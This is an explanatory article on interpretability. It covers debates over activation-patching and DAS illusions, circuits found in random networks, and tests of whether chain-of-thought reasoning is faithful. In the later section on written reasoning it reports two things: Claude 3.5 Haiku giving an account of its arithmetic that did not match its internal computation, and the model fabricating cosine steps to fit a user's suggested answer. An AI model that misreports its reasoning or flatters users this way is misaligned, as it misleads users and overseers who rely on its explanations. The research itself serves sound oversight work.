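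Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is weak. The learned MLP direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, and a patch can greatly reduce a small preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the shift in preference because several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work on others.

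The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Moving from x = 1 to x = 5 adds 4 to the output. If we describe the hidden state using h3, v and the opposite diagonal (1, −1, 0)/√2, the three contribute +4, +4 and −4 to that change. So we can say that the network copies x once, or that it copies x twice and cancels one copy. The XOR network had the same ambiguity. Wu and colleagues regard such alternatives as facts about the network rather than illusions.

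Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small example the distinction depends on the choice of axes. With a different choice, v becomes the unit that carries the input. They argue that a real model is different because such axes would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, and attention heads and MLP blocks seem to do different jobs. They also expect a direction like v in every MLP block between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these blocks contain signals that cancel almost exactly.

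The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than this suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, changing about 4% of answers through the MLP block and 70% through the residual stream, and concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Even if v is a real signal that another signal cancels, the two together contributed nothing to the answer.

### Effects that come from the training objective

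Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask, without relying on the word "illusion", how part of a state can change the output more than the whole state does. They compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same location from the other run. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its result can't reflect what a search was optimized for.

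They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, the sum is exact (4 + 4 − 4 = 4). A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't mean that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

Their formula also gives the largest effect that any single direction can have. In the three-unit network, patching that direction from the run on x = 5 gives an output of about 9.3, while copying the whole state gives 5. Searching for the largest output would therefore find this direction, but searching for an output that matches 5 would not.

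Tanyel and Ayvaz found this difference in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first trained directions in the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Directions trained with the usual DAS objective, which rewards a high probability for the new answer, typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of patching the whole state, depending on the model. Directions trained to match the true effect typically came within 3% of it.

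In the earlier layers of six small models, patching a direction learned with the usual objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state at the same location removed most of the excess.

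This explains much of the gap between learned directions and whole states, but it doesn't identify illusions. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). The misleading direction in their three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one.

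### Circuits in untrained networks

A flexible enough search can find a working circuit in a network that has learned nothing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues searched a large image classifier with random weights for a good subset of its connections, without changing any weight. The best subset classified photographs about as well as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way. The subset was sufficient for the task even though the full random network could not do it at all, so the ability came from the choice of connections.

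Learned directions show a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues gave the layer 8 MLP block random weights and trained a new direction in it, adding the effect of the patch to the real block's output. This direction reduced the model's preference for the right name even more than the original had. The effect depended mainly on the block's position in the model rather than on what the block had learned. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a remark from the benchmark CausalGym that DAS finds effects "even when the model has just been initialised". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to other methods that give plausible explanations of random networks.

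The risk for circuits depends on how much freedom the search has. Ramanujan and colleagues chose among millions of individual weights. DiscoGP and Edge Pruning also use gradient descent to choose what to keep, but GPT-2 small has only about 32,000 connections between components, and the components keep their trained weights. The search is therefore much less likely to create the whole ability, though it could still combine trained parts in a way the model never does.

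Researchers can check for this by running the same search, with the same budget, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search finds an equally good circuit of the same size, the original score is weak evidence of what the model learned. If the search fails, the trained model contains something useful, but the intact model may still not use it the way the circuit does, as with route r2 in network C, which exists but is unused.

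### Checking whether a circuit was in use

The most direct check is to compare the circuit's activity when it runs alone with its activity in the normal run on the same prompt. In network C, r2 is 1 in isolation but 0 in the normal run, which shows that the circuit did not produce the answer there. The check should also be informative for the three-connection IOI circuit from the previous section, because its one attention head seems to favor the correct name in isolation but normally works against it.

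In a large model, some mismatch is inevitable, because ablating the complement changes the inputs to almost everything else. The IOI backups start at 0.57 rather than zero and rise to 1.68, and researchers have no agreed limit for how much change is too much. A perfect match doesn't prove that the activity is used, either. In the three-unit network, h1 always has its normal value, but the network does not use it to compute the output. In network A, r1 behaves the same alone as in the normal run, so comparing its activity in the two runs does not reveal that r2 also fired.

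Researchers can control for backups directly by freezing suspected ones at their normal values, ablating part of the circuit, and checking whether the answer now disappears. They can also freeze one kind of response, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did when they held the model's attention patterns fixed after each patch. This removed 58% of the learned directions' total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. Much of the excess therefore came from changing where the model attended.

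However, freezing too many components gives the wrong result. If we freeze the name movers and ablate the S-inhibition heads, the model can still output "Mary", because the frozen activations already include those heads' effect. The S-inhibition heads would then appear to contribute nothing. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about how the circuit works to decide which later components are backups and which are the next step of the mechanism. Freezing also misses the contribution of a route like r1 in network A, where another active route is enough to produce the answer.

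Whole-state patching is most useful as a baseline for learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring its effect at the same location as the learned direction, both alone and together with one other location in the same layer, and reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of the larger result. If the learned direction has a clear effect but whole-state patching does not, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. The comparison takes at most five runs per test prompt and no training.

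But whole-state patching measures only a net effect, so it can't detect signals that cancel within a component, and it may miss effects that depend on three or more locations acting together. The rest of the model can also compensate for the patch. In network C, replacing r1's value with its value from an input where r1 is inactive turns r2 on, and the answer does not change. By this measure r1 has no effect, although it produced the answer. If we first freeze r2 at 0, the same patch removes the answer.

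## Applying the criterion to a model's written reasoning

Most people who use a model can't freeze or patch its components, but they can read what it writes. When a model explains an answer, we can ask whether the stated steps would give that answer if someone followed them, and whether the model followed them. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second, just as a circuit may be able to produce an answer that the model computed another way.

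### A correct method that the model did not use

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with units called features, which are easier to interpret, and drew a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. The graph shows two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, which handles only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

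When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Anyone who follows this method will get 95, but nothing in the graph carries a 1. The description is partly right, since the model did look up the last digit of 6 + 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the description doesn't match the computation because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

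The graph is an incomplete record of what the model did. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism. But they tested the last-digit path directly, on a prompt where the model uses the same addition to complete the year 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the year to 1998, as expected from the graph.

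The model described its method after answering, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its steps first and then takes them as input when writing the answer, so the steps can help produce it.

Even so, the written steps can give a false picture of how the model got them. In another of their examples, the model was asked for 5 times the cosine of 23423, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph indicates that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem with an easy square root, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader who accepts 0.8 as the cosine will find the rest of the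 working sufficient for the answer, even though the model derived 0.8 from the user's answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Researchers test sufficiency on text by giving a model the question with all or part of the reasoning and asking for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced two tests that many others adapted. In the first, researchers cut the reasoning short and check whether the model gives the same answer as it does with the full reasoning. In the second, they insert a mistake into a step, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) treats a changed answer as a sign that the model is not ignoring its reasoning.

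Unlike a circuit test, these tests let the model see the question. If a model can answer from the question alone, any piece of reasoning will seem sufficient, even if it contributes nothing. Researchers therefore need to know how well the model does with no reasoning, just as they need the empty circuit's score to interpret a faithfulness ratio. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) recommends measuring this as one of three basic controls.

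Garcia also found that corruption tests can detect mainly where the answer is written. The experiment gave a model with 3 billion parameters worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted only the closing line that stated the answer, the same corruption reduced accuracy by 4 points. When correct working ended in a wrong answer, models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right one. This effect was weaker in larger models, and one with 32 billion parameters copied the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. The solutions came from the dataset, so these results show how models read reasoning they are given, which may differ from how they use their own.

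Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching on reasoning the models wrote themselves. The models had to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts, stating each intermediate name. For each step, the researchers knew what the final answer would be if it had named something else. They changed the name in the text in one test, and in the other they left the text alone and patched in activations from a run where the model had written the other name.

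In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.9% for patching at layer 8 and 11.3% for patching at random positions. The gap between editing and patching was 20.2 percentage points on the shortest chains and 6.6 on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps.

Part of the gap may come from the patch being a weaker intervention. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. Even patching the relevant fact in the prompt, which the researchers treat as their method's upper limit, produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The true dependence could therefore be higher than 76.9%.

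### Scoring individual steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time and by showing the model each sentence alone. Necessity is how often a removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is how often a single sentence recovers it. They combine the two as

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

SLRC stands for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity, and they interpret a low score as a sign that the reasoning is decorative. These are some of their results on GSM8K:

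| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.863 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

Basu and Chakraborty argue that if any one sentence of a model's written reasoning is enough to produce the answer, the answer does not depend on a chain of steps. The sufficiency of a single step therefore counts against the written reasoning as an explanation, although sufficiency is a point in favour of an explanation based on circuits.

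Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, count sufficiency in a step's favour instead. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, in the steps before it, or in both, and measure the model's probability of giving its original final answer:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

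The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the absolute values of these two differences. On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less.

The two scores can disagree completely about the same step. If we apply both formulas to simple cases, treating steps like the routes in the toy networks, we get:

| Step | Necessity | Sufficiency | SLRC | TTS |
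|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does all the work alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two steps that are both needed (as in network B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One of two steps that are each enough (as in network A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SLRC gives the same score to the step that fully determines the answer and the step that contributes nothing. It also gives redundant steps a score of 0, so a model that solves a problem twice to check its answer could appear not to use its reasoning. TTS at least separates steps that contribute nothing from the others.

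But TTS has a different weakness because it is based on the answer the model gives immediately after the step being tested. A step that sets up an equation may have little effect on that answer, even if all the later steps depend on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect from this design. Still, the model they tested mostly kept its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, so many of those steps were dispensable when the rest remained.

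Scores for single steps also can't show whether a model needs the text as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the maths problems right with written reasoning and 2% without, though removing one step rarely mattered. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model needs to write something but that its steps are interchangeable. I doubt the 2% measures the model's ability. Without reasoning, it also got only 3% right when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but a score that far below chance suggests the model was not giving a usable answer.

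### Shorter texts that still give the answer

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the probability of necessity and sufficiency to reasoning steps. They start from reasoning that reaches the correct answer, replace one step, and have a model rewrite the rest. If the new versions are usually still correct, they drop the original step. In one setting, this shortened solutions to a set of maths problems from an average of 50.3 steps to 11.0, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%.

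The result helps make models cheaper to run, but it isn't evidence about how the model reached its original answer. "Sufficient" here means leading to the correct answer, and a shorter solution can do that without matching the process behind the longer one.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) produce the closest textual equivalent of a minimal sufficient circuit. They kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning, so the question alone was not enough. They then removed reasoning steps one at a time for as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

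The sentence "The answer is 21" would pass that test by itself if 21 were correct. Nikankin and colleagues therefore removed such sentences and also required the remaining text to be something the model would be reasonably likely to write. Most circuit tests have no equivalent of this second condition.

Across five models and two sets of problems, the shortened texts averaged 18–31% of the steps the model had written by the time it had enough to answer. Removing steps in random order did nearly as well, leaving 22–33%. These percentages exclude any later steps, which can make up much of the text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

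### Several sources for the same answer

A model can take its answer from its written steps and from the question at the same time. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found this in Llama-2 7B, an older open model from Meta, on puzzles about imaginary creatures. In one, the model was told "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus" and had to reason step by step about whether Max is bright.

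For each step, Dutta and colleagues identified attention heads whose output favoured the right next word, then traced the source of that word. Several heads, all in the second half of the model, favoured the same word at once. Some took it from the question, some from the reasoning written so far, and some from solved examples earlier in the prompt, where the word had a different role. The model drew on its earlier written steps when it had to infer something new, such as that Max is a tumpus, but could use the question when it only had to copy a fact.

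They looked for these pathways without switching any off, which avoids activating backups. But tracing where heads attend doesn't measure how much the answer depended on each source. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes similar findings. In these findings, a model tries to solve the problem directly while also following the written procedure, and the two approaches converge in later layers.

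These parallel sources make tests on the written text harder to interpret. If the question and a written step both supply the answer, as the two routes do in network A, deleting the step may not change the model's answer even though the model was using it.

### Tasks that need written steps

Defenders of written reasoning as evidence can reply that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing a token. It can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Dutta and colleagues cite a proof that transformers of fixed depth can't directly solve certain arithmetic problems of every size, but can if they write out the steps. If a model reliably solves such a problem only when it writes, some of the computation must depend on the text.

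Jia and Mu (2026) provide experimental support in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, and made it continue from there.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

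The maths errors were numerical and the others were verbal, so Jia and Mu also tried the opposite combinations. Verbal errors in the school maths led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, and numerical errors in the arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from task difficulty. But models may also be worse at detecting mistakes in harder tasks, so some of the increase could reflect poor checking.

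A model's answer doesn't always depend more on its stated steps when the problem is harder. In the smaller of the two models that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested, patching a step produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on chains of two facts, but only 29.7% on chains of six. In the larger model, the figure stayed between 75% and 79%.

The reply also has limits. Jia and Mu's test can show that the text constrains the answer, but not that it reflects the model's internal computation, a distinction they make themselves. A model could even benefit from writing text without using what the words mean. Garcia cites earlier work in which filler tokens served as hidden steps of computation.

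The argument also assumes that the model solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate the cosine of 23423, but the user had already given it an answer, and it chose its written steps to fit that answer. A user might expect the steps to be essential because the calculation was too hard for the model.
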